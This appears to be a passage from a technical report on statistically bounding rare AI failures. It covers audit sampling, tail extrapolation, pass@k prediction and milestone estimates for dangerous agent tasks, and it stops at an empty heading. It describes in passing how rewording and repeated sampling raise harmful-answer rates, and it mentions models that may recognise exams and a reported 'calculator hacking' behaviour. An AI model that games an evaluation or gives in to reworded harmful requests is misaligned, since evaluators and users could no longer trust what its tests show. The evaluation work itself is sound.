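If the developer can change records after learning which ones were drawn, the audit guarantees nothing, because the developer could correct the 3,000 chosen records and leave failures in all the others. A predictable draw has the same weakness: if the evaluator always checks every 33rd record, for example, the developer can put the failures in between. The developer also must not be able to withhold a chosen record or ask for a new draw after a bad result. The evaluator can count missing records as bad. Records that never reached the list are outside the guarantee and have to count as part of the missing share s from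 the previous section.

Cryptographic commitments can help show that records were fixed before the sample was drawn. The developer first publishes a short code computed from the records, and if the records are changed later, they no longer match it. *TRUST* (2026) proposes a leaderboard based on such commitments and claims that it would eliminate selective submission. But a commitment can't by itself reveal results that the developer never entered.

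For tests before release, *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a "sealed exam" whose organisers publish the tasks only after the results. If developers also have to hand over a fixed model before the organisers draw the tasks, they can't tune it to the chosen ones. The draw then supports a claim about how that model performs on the whole pool of tasks under exam conditions, although the model may still recognise the exam.

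Auditing logs of real use largely avoids that problem, since the model produced those outputs before anyone drew the sample. In the running example, the evaluator could check a random 3,000 answers after the model had answered all 1,000,000 prompts. If all 3,000 were clean, the 95% upper limit would be about 1,000 failures among the million. But any failures would already have happened, and the limit would apply to the next million prompts only if they resembled these.

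## What must be assumed to go beyond the largest observation

A secret random draw prevents a developer from influencing which outputs are sampled, but it doesn't limit how high the unsampled scores can be. Even if the 1,000 test outputs in the running example are independent draws from the same population as the 1,000,000 later ones, we can't put an upper limit on the worst later risk score without an assumption about scores higher than any in the test.

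### What concentration inequalities cover

A concentration inequality is an upper bound on the probability that a sample statistic lies far from its expected or population value. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, applies to the mean of n independent scores that all lie between two known limits, a and b:

P(|sample mean − population mean| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt² / (b − a)²)

For 1,000 scores between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is 5% when t is 0.043. The sample mean is therefore within 0.043 of the population mean with at least 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution between those limits. Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare events because it must also hold for the most variable case, a failure rate near 50%. If none of 1,000 outputs fails, the one-sided version gives an upper limit of 3.9% on the failure rate, while the rule of three gives 0.3%.

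The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers the whole distribution. Let F(x) be the share of the population that scores x or less, and F̂(x) the same share in the sample. Then

P(largest gap between F̂ and F > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

At any single x, this bound is Hoeffding's inequality for the share of scores up to x, and the DKW inequality extends it to every x at once. Reeve (2024) writes in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* that Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved a bound of this form in 1956, and that Pascal Massart obtained the best possible constant in 1990.

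With 1,000 draws and 95% confidence, ε is 4.3 percentage points. The population's 90% quantile therefore lies between the sample's 85.7% and 94.3% quantiles, and the same margin applies to every other quantile. All of the sample lies at or below its highest score, so the inequality shows only that at least 95.7% of the population does too. It gives no upper limit for the top 4.3%. Wilks's method reaches the 99.7% quantile because it applies to one rank instead of all of them. Reeve also derives a margin that narrows towards the tails, which reduces the share of the population without an upper limit but cannot reduce it to zero.

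*Variations and extensions of the Gaussian concentration inequality, Part I* (2018) explains that any order statistic, such as the sample median, is equivalent to a random rank between 0% and 100% that the population's quantile function converts into a score. For a given sample size, the rank has the same distribution in every continuous population. These inequalities can control the rank, but not the quantile function. The chance that the sample median's rank is more than 10 percentage points from 50% is at most 27% with 100 draws and about 4 in a billion with 1,000.

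The error in the median's value is roughly its error in rank divided by the density of the population near the median. In the earlier mix of short refusals and long answers, a tiny error in rank can move the median from one group to the other. Exponential bounds on the value therefore need an assumption about the density. *Statistically Optimal Robust Mean and Covariance Estimation for Anisotropic Gaussians* (2023) proves such bounds for several regular distributions, including the normal.

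The sample maximum's percentile rank in the full output distribution is less uncertain than the sample median's. With 1,000 draws, its standard deviation is about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the median. But converting that rank into a score requires knowing the quantile function in the upper tail, where the evaluator has almost no data.

The same gap appears in a formula that Angell and colleagues use for unseen queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that the highest of n independent queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. The formula is exact, but the evaluator has to estimate F from the evaluation set. If the evaluator does this by counting the 1,000 test queries, the estimate of F is 0.999 just below the highest observed value and 1 above it. For 1,000,000 queries, the estimated chance therefore drops from almost 100%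 to zero at that value. Any other answer depends on how the evaluator extends F beyond the data.

### A bound on the expected maximum

One possible assumption is that high scores become rare at least as fast as they do in a normal distribution. A variable X with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every number λ,

E[e^(λX)] ≤ e^(λ²σ²/2)

where E means the expected value. A normal variable with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality. According to *Four lectures on probabilistic methods for data science* (2016), every bounded variable is also sub-Gaussian for some σ, but the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution is not.

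Let M be the highest of N such variables. For any positive λ,

e^(λE[M]) ≤ E[e^(λM)] ≤ E[e^(λX₁)] + … + E[e^(λX_N)] ≤ N e^(λ²σ²/2)

The first step is Jensen's inequality, which holds because the exponential function curves upwards. The second holds because e^(λM) is one of the terms in a sum of positive numbers, and the third applies the definition N times. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/λ + λσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln N)/σ, the value that *Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra* (2023) also uses, and the bound becomes

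E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln N)

The bound is 3.7σ for 1,000 draws and 5.3σ for 1,000,000. It doesn't require independent draws, so it also holds for correlated prompts. For independent normal draws, it is nearly sharp in large samples, according to *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026). The expected maximum of 1,000,000 such draws is about 4.9σ. The bound is very inaccurate for small samples, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. For ten draws, it gives 2.15σ, while the true value is 1.54σ.

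Both σ and the tail condition are assumptions about unseen values, and the sample's standard deviation cannot safely be used as σ. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except that one output in 100,000 scores 50. A test of 1,000 outputs has a 99% chance of containing none of these outliers. An evaluator who then uses the sample's standard deviation of about 1 as σ will calculate that the expected maximum of 1,000,000 scores is at most 5.3, but the deployment will include about ten scores of 50. This population is still sub-Gaussian, but its σ is at least 10, and nothing in the test would suggest a value that high.

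A known range gives a valid σ, equal to half the width of the range, but the resulting bound may be useless. For scores between 0 and 1, σ is at most 0.5, and the bound for 1,000,000 draws is 2.6 above the mean, well past the highest possible score.

Weaker assumptions lead to higher bounds. *Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference* (2020) extends the argument to variables with heavier tails, such as sub-gamma variables. The bound for sub-gamma variables includes a term proportional to ln N, which grows faster than the square root of ln N.

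### Three tails compared

The assumed shape of the tail matters more the further an evaluator extrapolates. The table compares a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, where the fraction of the population above x is 1/x² for any x above 1. The last two columns give the range that contains the highest score in 90% of samples.

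| Distribution | Score that one in 1,000 exceeds | Score that one in 1,000,000 exceeds | Ratio | Highest of 1,000 draws | Highest of 1,000,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.09 | 4.75 | 1.5 | 2.75 to 3.88 | 4.53 to 5.32 |
| Exponential | 6.91 | 13.82 | 2 | 5.81 to 9.88 | 12.72 to 16.79 |
| Pareto | 31.6 | 1,000 | 32 | 18 to 140 | 578 to 4,415 |

If an evaluator estimates that one output in 1,000 scores above 10, then by these ratios the one-in-a-million score would be 15, 20 or 316. A sample of 1,000 would easily distinguish three populations that followed these distributions over their whole range. But the populations could be identical up to the 99.9% quantile and differ only above it, and then the sample would contain, on average, only one score from the part where they differ.

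The highest score also becomes more predictable in some populations than in others. For normal samples, *Concentration inequalities for order statistics* (Boucheron and Thomas, 2012) gives the variance of the maximum as roughly proportional to 1/ln n, and that of the median as roughly proportional to 1/n. Going from 1,000 draws to 1,000,000 reduces the standard deviation of the median about 32-fold, from 0.040 to 0.0013. The standard deviation of the maximum falls only from about 0.35 to 0.25, so the maximum does become more predictable, but slowly.

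For the exponential distribution, the spread of the maximum levels off as the sample grows. Suppose n light bulbs have independent exponential lifetimes averaging one year. The first bulb fails after 1/n years on average, the next after a further 1/(n − 1), and so on until the last one, which lasts another year on average. These waiting times are independent, a result that Boucheron and Thomas call Rényi's representation. The longest lifetime therefore has mean 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and variance 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n². The mean keeps rising with n, but the variance approaches π²/6, so the standard deviation is about 1.28 years for both 1,000 bulbs and 1,000,000.

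The typical size of the Pareto maximum and the width of its 90% range both grow in proportion to √n, and its variance is infinite at every sample size. Even an evaluator who knew the distribution exactly could predict the highest of 1,000,000 scores only to within a factor of about eight.

### The extreme value theorems

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem reduces the possible limits for the maximum to a single formula. Let M_n be the highest of n independent draws from one distribution. Suppose that, after subtracting some number b_n and dividing by some positive number a_n, its distribution approaches a fixed form that is not concentrated on a single value. With a suitable choice of those numbers, the limit must be

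P((M_n − b_n)/a_n ≤ x) → exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ))

which becomes exp(−e^(−x)) when ξ is 0. The score that one draw in n exceeds can serve as b_n. The number ξ is the tail shape parameter, and its sign determines which of three families the limit belongs to.

| Tail shape parameter | Limiting family | Tail | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Weibull | Ends at a finite limit | Uniform (ξ = −1) |
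| Zero | Gumbel | Roughly exponential | Normal, exponential, lognormal |
| Positive | Fréchet | Heavy | Pareto with exponent 2 (ξ = 0.5) |

A second theorem, named after Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, describes all values above a high threshold u instead of only the maximum. Under the same condition, the amount by which they exceed the threshold approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution, with the same ξ and a scale β:

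P(X − u > y, given that X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

or e^(−y/β) when ξ is 0. If a share ζ of the population lies above u, the score that one draw in N exceeds is approximately

u + (β/ξ) × [(Nζ)^ξ − 1]

or u + β ln(Nζ) when ξ is 0. An evaluator can estimate β and ξ from the scores above the threshold and use this formula to go beyond the highest one.

The result is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 test scores lie above the threshold u, and β is 1. The one-in-a-million score is then 4.4 above the threshold if ξ is −0.2, 10.8 if ξ is 0, and 38.5 if ξ is 0.2. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) cites a standard approximation for the standard error of the estimated ξ, (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of scores above the threshold. With 50 such scores and ξ near 0, the standard error is 0.14, so the test could not reliably distinguish these three values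 of ξ.

Neither theorem guarantees that a limit exists. The number of coin tosses before the first head, for example, has no limiting distribution of this kind. Knowing ξ also isn't always enough to predict extreme scores. The normal and lognormal distributions both have ξ = 0, but the one-in-a-million score is 1.5 times the one-in-a-thousand score for a standard normal variable and 5.3 times for a standard lognormal one.

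### How high is high enough

The theorems describe what happens as the sample size or threshold rises without limit, so they can't be used to tell whether the top 5% of scores in a particular test is far enough into the tail. A threshold that is too low includes scores that don't yet follow the generalised Pareto distribution, while one that is too high leaves too few scores to fit. In a test of 1,000 outputs, a threshold at the 95% quantile leaves 50 scores and one at the 99% quantile leaves ten.

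The problem occurs in a normal population even without sampling error. Matching the generalised Pareto distribution to the exact mean and variance of the excesses over the 95% quantile gives ξ = −0.13. With this value, no score can be more than 5.2 standard deviations above the mean, although a normal distribution has no upper limit. The fit puts the one-in-a-million score at 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, when the true value is 4.75. About six outputs in a million would exceed that forecast.

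Zhou found that the estimated ξ changed much more with the threshold in real data. The study ran 30,000 prompts on each of four open-weight models, and an automated classifier gave every output a toxicity score between 0 and 1. For one model, Mistral-Nemo, the estimated ξ was 1.21 with the threshold at the 95% quantile, which implies an extremely heavy tail. With the threshold at the 99% quantile, it was −1.01, which implies a hard upper limit. The scores did have an upper limit of 1, and many of the highest were just below it.

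Zhou then converted each score s to its log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), which have no upper limit. At the 99% threshold, the estimates for the four models now fell between −0.18 and 0. The apparent heavy tails had come from fitting the distribution to scores bunched near their upper limit. Tail shape depends on the chosen scale as well as the model. For example, if X is exponential with mean 1, then e^(X/2) follows the Pareto distribution in the earlier comparison, although both scales rank the outputs identically.

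Sampling error can be just as misleading. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, Zhou added random noise to a model's internal representation of its input, and the estimated ξ rose from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts per condition, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. A standard test of fit had not detected a problem in the pilot. These results come from one set of prompts and two ways of scoring the outputs, so they don't show that such estimates always fail for language models.

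### Grounds for a tail assumption

A known limit on the score is the firmest basis for an upper limit on the maximum. If a developer's software cuts off every reply at 4,000 tokens, no reply will be longer, and the evaluator doesn't need to extrapolate. A limit also rules out a positive ξ on that scale. But a limit can be too high to be useful. For example, elicitation probabilities can't exceed 1, but that doesn't rule out a prompt that brings out the behaviour every time.

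The mechanism that produces the scores can justify assuming a light tail. *The power of selection* gives the usual argument for a normal distribution, that the sum of many small random effects is roughly normal. This approximation is best near the middle of the distribution. The sum of 100 independent exponential effects looks close to normal, but its chance of exceeding the one-in-a-million score of a normal distribution with the same mean and variance is about 14 in a million. If effects multiply instead of adding, the result tends towards a lognormal distribution, which has a much heavier tail. The argument also fails if a separate mechanism produces the extreme scores, as when a jailbreak switches a model from refusing to complying.

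Measurements from much larger samples of similar systems' outputs can replace part of the extrapolation. A developer with several million scored outputs from an earlier model can estimate the one-in-a-thousand and one-in-a-million scores directly, then assume that the new model's tail has a similar shape. Such evidence already exists for reward models, which score outputs during training. Zhou cites 2024 work by Kwa and colleagues, who examined two reward models and concluded that such models are light-tailed in practice. The assumption is weakest for new behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so its tail could not have been estimated from earlier models' logs, however large.

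## Predicting success over many attempts from a few

An evaluator also has to extrapolate when a model will get more attempts at a task than the test allowed. A developer may let a model try a programming problem hundreds of times and keep a solution that works, and a user may send the same forbidden request repeatedly. In both cases, the evaluator needs to estimate pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, counting a harmful answer to the forbidden request as a success. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a set of tasks, pass@k is the average of this value over the tasks.

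### When the test has enough attempts

Suppose c of n recorded attempts at a task succeeded. For any k up to n, the standard estimate is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k of the n attempts, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to pick only failures. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the estimate as the probability that k attempts picked at random from the n include at least one success. Any k of the attempts are independent, so the estimate is correct on average. With two successes in ten attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%. Using the observed success rate of 20% as p in 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 67.2%, but this shortcut is too low on average.

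According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), Chen and colleagues introduced the estimator in their paper on the Codex programming model because the simpler method of generating only k samples gives very noisy results. The estimator is valid only if the n attempts are independent draws from the model's outputs. *Beyond Pass@k* warns against setting n to the number of test cases a single program has to pass, since test cases are not separate attempts.

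Even a correct formula can give imprecise estimates. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula's variance for the smallest and largest values of k. For a task with a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, the standard deviation is 1 percentage point for pass@1 but 48 points for pass@100, because when k equals the number of attempts, the estimate can only be 0 or 100%. Averaging over 128 such tasks reduces the 48 points to about 4.

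The formula doesn't work when k is larger than n, since it is impossible to choose 200 attempts from 100. No other formula can be unbiased for every possible success rate in this case, because the expected value of any estimate based on n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while 1 − (1 − p)^k has degree k. To predict pass@k beyond n, an evaluator has to use results from other tasks and assume how success rates vary among them.

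### Why the average success rate is not enough

Three invented sets of tasks all have an average success rate of 1%. In the middle row, success rates follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, here α = 0.1 and β = 9.9. Most of these tasks have rates very close to zero, and a few have much higher ones.

| Success rates across tasks | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@10,000 |
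|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every task | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| Beta distribution with mean 1% | 1% | 7.0% | 22% | 50% |
| 100% on 1 task in 100, 0 on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

One attempt at each task reveals only the average rate, so if that average is 1%, pass@100 could be anything from 1% to 63%.

A second attempt at each task rules out some values of pass@100 but still leaves a wide range. Suppose that in one set of tasks, one in ten has a success rate of 10% and the rest have a success rate of zero. In another set, one task in 1,090 has a success rate of 100% and the rest have a success rate of 1 in 110. In both sets, two attempts both succeed on 0.1% of tasks, exactly one succeeds on 1.8%, and both fail on 98.1%. Two attempts per task therefore can't distinguish the sets, however many tasks are sampled. Yet pass@100 is 10% in the first set and 60% in the second.

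*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) states that with n attempts per task, the success counts determine only the first n moments of the distribution of success rates (the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n, where p is a task's success rate). Pass@k depends on the first k moments, so when k is larger than n, the data can at best narrow it to a range. Predicting a single value requires a statistical model to supply the missing moments.

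### Fitting a distribution of success rates

Kazdan and colleagues take them from a beta distribution. They assume that each task's success rate is a draw from such a distribution, and that the number of successes in b attempts at the task is then binomial. The probability of s successes, averaged over the possible rates, is

C(b, s) × Be(s + α, b − s + β) / Be(α, β)

where Be is the beta function, the integral that makes a beta distribution's probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying these probabilities over all tasks gives the likelihood of the whole record, and a computer searches for the α and β that maximise it. This beta-binomial fit uses the counts directly, so a task with no successes in five attempts has less influence than one with none in 500.

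The fitted distribution then gives the prediction. According to *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), the average of (1 − p)^k over a beta distribution is a simple product:

1 − pass@k = β/(α+β) × (β+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (β+k−1)/(α+β+k−1)

For large k, this share of unsolved tasks falls in proportion to k^(−α). With α = 0.1, halving the share takes about 1,000 times as many attempts. α describes how many tasks have success rates near zero, and small errors in α matter more as k grows.

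The same fit can predict the outcome for one task. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) updates the shared distribution with a task's own record, which changes α to α + s and β to β + b − s. In the middle row of the table, a task that failed all ten attempts would have a 17% chance of at least one success in 100 more, and a task that succeeded once in ten attempts would have an 87% chance. Using each task's observed rate instead would give 0% and almost 100%.

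Kazdan and colleagues also change how the evaluator allocates attempts among tasks. Their rule picks the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. Tasks that succeed quickly soon stop receiving attempts, because pass@1000 is almost the same whether a task's success rate is 25% or 75%. For a simpler estimator, they derive that the ideal number of attempts at a task with success rate p is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), which is largest at p = 1/(2k). If k is 1,000, a task with a success rate of 1 in 2,000 should get about 3,000 times as many attempts as one with a rate of 1 in 100. The evaluator doesn't know these rates in advance, so the rule uses past successes to approximate the ideal allocation.

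### How well the predictions do

Two earlier methods served as comparisons. The more common one fits a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k for the available attempts, then extends the line to larger k. Kazdan and colleagues object that the plotted points all come from the same attempts, that some are much noisier than others, and that the curve may not be straight. The curve can be steep while a model solves the easier tasks and then flatten, so a line fitted to the steep part ends up far too high. The other method, by Schaeffer and colleagues, estimates each task's success rate from its record, sorts the estimates into bins, and fits a beta distribution to the bins.

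The test data included 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 128 tasks or prompts from each of several benchmarks, covering programming contests, mathematics and harmful requests. Each method used only a small part of these data, and the true values came from the full record. In one comparison, the methods used 10,000 attempts in total, or about 78 per task. The straight-line method often predicted success rates above 100%, and the binned method consistently underestimated pass@k for large k. The beta-binomial method came closest to the true values across the models and benchmarks, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

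The study also gives exact errors for simulated data, with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 over 64 tasks and an average of four attempts per task. These correspond to typical pass@1000 errors of about 0.4 percentage points for the beta-binomial fit with equal attempts and 0.2 points with attempts directed to the hardest tasks. The binned method's errors are 17 and 5 points, respectively. This is an easy case for the beta-binomial fit, because an even spread is itself a beta distribution and the true pass@1000 is about 99.9%. On the real benchmarks, Kazdan and colleagues could not easily separate the benefit of directing the attempts from that of the better fit.

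Short extrapolations have worked well in other studies. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) predicted the share of 99 programming problems that a model solves in all five of five runs. A beta-binomial fit to two runs was off by 2.3 percentage points on average, and a fit to three runs by 1.5. Assuming every problem had the model's average success rate gave an error of about 34 points. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) found that Kazdan and colleagues' approach improved predictions of pass@k on mathematics questions for up to ten attempts.

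Long extrapolations are much less reliable. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) compares a prompt whose success rate is 1 in 1,000 with one whose rate is 1 in 100,000. Each will most likely show no success in 256 attempts, but over 4,096 attempts the first has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once and the second has a 4% chance. The paper fitted a model to 256 attempts per prompt and used it to predict how two kinds of further training would change pass@4096. The predicted effects were +1.2 and −0.3 percentage points, but the measured effects were −0.33 and +0.80, so both predictions had the wrong sign. These effects were small compared with the paper's estimated uncertainty of about 6 points. The paper recommends trusting such a fit only up to about as many attempts as the evaluator made.

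A good fit to the recorded counts doesn't prove that the fitted distribution is correct. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* allowed for mixtures of several beta distributions, and a single one scored better on a standard criterion in 95% of its fits to repeated tasks. But a handful of trials per task may be too few to reveal a second component. Kazdan and colleagues could not check predictions for success rates below 1 in 10,000, and they note that large developers need predictions for far more attempts than the study's data covered.

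### Tasks that never succeed

Under any beta distribution, pass@k approaches 100% as k grows, because the distribution assumes every task has some chance of success. If some tasks are impossible for the model, the prediction must eventually be too high. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a case in which 50 of 100 tasks had a success rate of 30% and the other 50 had a success rate of zero. The true pass@1000 is 50%. A beta distribution with the same mean and variance as these success rates gives about 98%.

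When every task got the same number of attempts, the beta-binomial prediction was too high and improved slowly as the budget grew. When the evaluator directed most attempts to the hardest tasks, the prediction quickly approached the true value. The model solves the easy tasks early, so nearly all the remaining attempts go to the impossible ones, and the many failures there push the fitted distribution much closer to zero. For a large enough k, the prediction would still rise above 50%.

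Another remedy, which Kazdan and colleagues also tried, is to model a separate share of tasks as having a success rate of exactly zero. An evaluator can't tell from the data whether a task belongs in that share or merely has a very low rate. To be 95% confident that a task has at most a 5% chance of any success in k attempts, an evaluator needs about 58 × k attempts without a success.

All of these predictions also assume that attempts are independent and have the same success rate, so they don't cover an attacker who revises a prompt after each refusal, or an agent that reads the error message from its last attempt.

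### More prompts or more outputs

The table shows Angell and colleagues' repeated-sampling results for all five models. Each figure is the share of the 313 harmful requests that received at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy output | 10,000 sampled outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
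| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B when they drew few samples per request, but more when they drew over 1,000. Which of the two models is safer therefore depends on how many times a user can retry a request.

The wording of a request mattered at least as much as the number of times it was repeated. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without adding any jailbreak. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version by importance sampling, which draws from a distribution in which harmful answers are common and then reweights them. Rewording often changed this probability by several orders of magnitude. For example, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about 1 in a million when it was asked for the best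 way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for the rewording with the highest estimate, which asked how to spread such beliefs most potently. Picking the highest of 25 estimates favours those that are too high by luck, but in ordinary sampling the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers in fewer attempts.

In that example, sampling 10,000 outputs from the original wording would have less than a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer. Sampling 20 outputs from each of the 25 rewordings, or 500 in total, would have at least a 98% chance. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model will ever help with a request should therefore vary the wording before sampling one version thousands of times. Attackers can gain from combining rewording with repeated sampling. Angell and colleagues cite work by Beyer and colleagues, which found that drawing several outputs per jailbreak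 prompt makes attacks more successful and more efficient.

The best division of a budget depends on the quantity that the evaluator wants. For the average failure rate, let V_b be the variance between prompts and V_w the average variance within one. With m independent prompts and b outputs to each, the variance of the estimate is

(V_b + V_w/b) / m

If outputs are the only expense, one output per prompt is best, as with other clustered draws. If preparing a new prompt costs R times as much as generating and judging an output, the best number of outputs per prompt is √(R × V_w/V_b), or 1 if the formula gives less than 1. In Miller's example, V_w is twice V_b, so the best number is ten when R is 50.

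Sampling one output per prompt is a poor way to predict pass@k, because it does not show how much success rates vary between prompts. The evaluator needs repeated outputs, mostly for prompts that have not yet produced the behaviour, as in the rule of Kazdan and colleagues. That rule would be wrong for finding the worst-query risk. For that, the evaluator should take extra outputs from prompts that have already produced the behaviour or come close, since the others are unlikely to have the highest elicitation probability.

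### Milestones and expert help for agents

Long agent tasks are expensive to repeat, and agents may succeed at the dangerous ones so rarely that no affordable number of runs includes a success. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate such low success rates. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both on tasks that the agents could complete often enough for their success rates to be measured directly.

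The milestone method divides a task into steps that the agent must complete in order. The evaluator starts the agent many times at the beginning of each step, as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates:

P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(last step, given the one before)

If a task has four steps with a success rate of 10% each, the agent completes the whole task about once in 10,000 runs. A test of 400 full runs would show no success 96% of the time. If the evaluator instead started the agent 100 times at each step, they would see about ten successes per step. Multiplying the four success rates would then estimate the overall rate to within a factor of about two. Højmark and colleagues proved that this product has a lower variance than the success rate from full runs when the steps are necessary.

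They then compared the estimates with the measured success rates on ten tasks, with 100 full runs per task and 100 starts per step. When a run counted as a success only if the agent completed every step in the prescribed order, the measured rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on one task. When only the final answer counted, the measured rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it because agents had reached correct answers by routes the milestones did not include. Højmark and colleagues had chosen highly sequential tasks that favoured the method, so the bias could be worse on open-ended work such as repairing a large program.

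Expert best-of-N estimates a model's success rate on tasks without clear steps. At each point, the model proposes several continuations, ranked by the probability it assigns them, and a human expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. Picking the continuation at rank i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). This factor is 1/2 even when the expert picks the top continuation, so a task with ten such choices gets an estimate of 1 in 1,024, although the model may need no help. The estimates were too low on every task and correlated little with the measured rates.

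More recent work also uses milestones, but to set an upper limit on the chance of success. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that fails every test at every milestone and ask how many attempts it could get in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed a chosen level. The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails. They reanalysed a four-step task on which two early Gemini models had failed all ten tests at each step. If every step had a success rate of 8.8%, forty failures in a row would have a probability of 2.5%, so at 97.5% confidence the product of the four rates is at most 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600.

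If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. Among B attempts, each at a single step, such a streak can end in B − 3 places, so the chance of completion is at most (B − 3)/16,600. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the limit based on the same test results is at most ten attempts. When Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues varied the number of steps, the number of tests and the required confidence, the limits in the two cases differed by factors from 2 to about 7,200.

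When the allowed risk is very low, the method's most efficient plan splits the tests equally among the milestones in the stretches that the agent would rarely complete within its allowed attempts, with almost none on the stretches it would nearly always complete.

These limits still assume that no other route leads to the goal, an assumption that failed in the tests by Højmark and colleagues. They also assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than from the prepared starting points, whatever happened earlier in the run. This second assumption can fail when the same cause affects success at several steps. Suppose 5% of runs begin under conditions in which every step succeeds, and every step fails in the rest. Testing four steps separately would show a 5% success rate at each. Multiplying these rates would give a 1 in 160,000 chance of completing the task, but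 the agent would complete it in 1 run out of 20.

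## Extrapolating from the highest risk scores

A deployment of 1,000,000 prompts will probably include some that are more dangerous than any in a 1,000-prompt test. Repeatedly sampling the tested prompts does not show how dangerous those new prompts are. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues introduced the Gumbel-tail method, which uses the highest risk scores from a test to forecast the worst-query risk among a much larger number of new prompts.

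### Scores for prompts that did not fail

Suppose two models each give 1,000 harmless outputs to the same 1,000 prompts. The highest elicitation probability among the prompts is 1 in 100 for one model and 1 in a trillion for the other. Both models pass every test, but an evaluator who knows these probabilities can tell that the first is much closer to failing. The evaluator can also use the differences between prompts to predict future risk. If a model's risk climbs steeply from its tenth-worst prompt to its worst, it is likely to have much worse prompts among the next million.

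Estimating a probability of 1 in a trillion by sampling would take trillions of outputs for a single prompt. An evaluator can instead choose one harmful sentence and calculate the chance that the model would answer with exactly that sentence, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to its successive tokens. If the sentence has 12 tokens and each has a probability of 0.1, the product is 1 in a trillion. The calculation needs only one pass through the model per prompt, and it works even if the model has never produced the sentence. But a model can give the same information in many other words, so the chance of a harmful answer may be much higher than the chance of that one sentence.

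### Fitting and extending the line

The method has five steps, in which all logarithms are natural.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of the m test inputs.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Rank the scores, and estimate for each of the highest ten its survival S, the share of the whole population that scores higher.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to those ten points by least squares.
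5. Extend the line to the score that one input in n exceeds, and convert that score back to a probability.

The conversion in step 2 keeps the forecast probability between 0 and 1. A straight line fitted to p itself would eventually rise above 1, as the straight-line forecasts of pass@k did. The score ψ rises without limit as p approaches 1 and falls without limit as p approaches 0, so every point on the extended line corresponds to a valid probability.

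For step 3, the ith highest of m scores gets an estimated survival of i/(m + 1). Schwarzer and Niekum inferred this rule from the positions of the points in a graph by Jones and colleagues, who do not state it.

In step 5, the survival is 1/n, and its logarithm is −log n. Putting this into the equation of the line gives −log n = aQ(n) + b, so

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The slope a is negative, because fewer inputs reach higher scores. The forecast probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))). Jones and colleagues print the formula for Q(n) with log n − b instead of log n + b, but the minus sign does not follow from the equation just above the formula. Schwarzer and Niekum use the plus sign.

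### A forecast by hand

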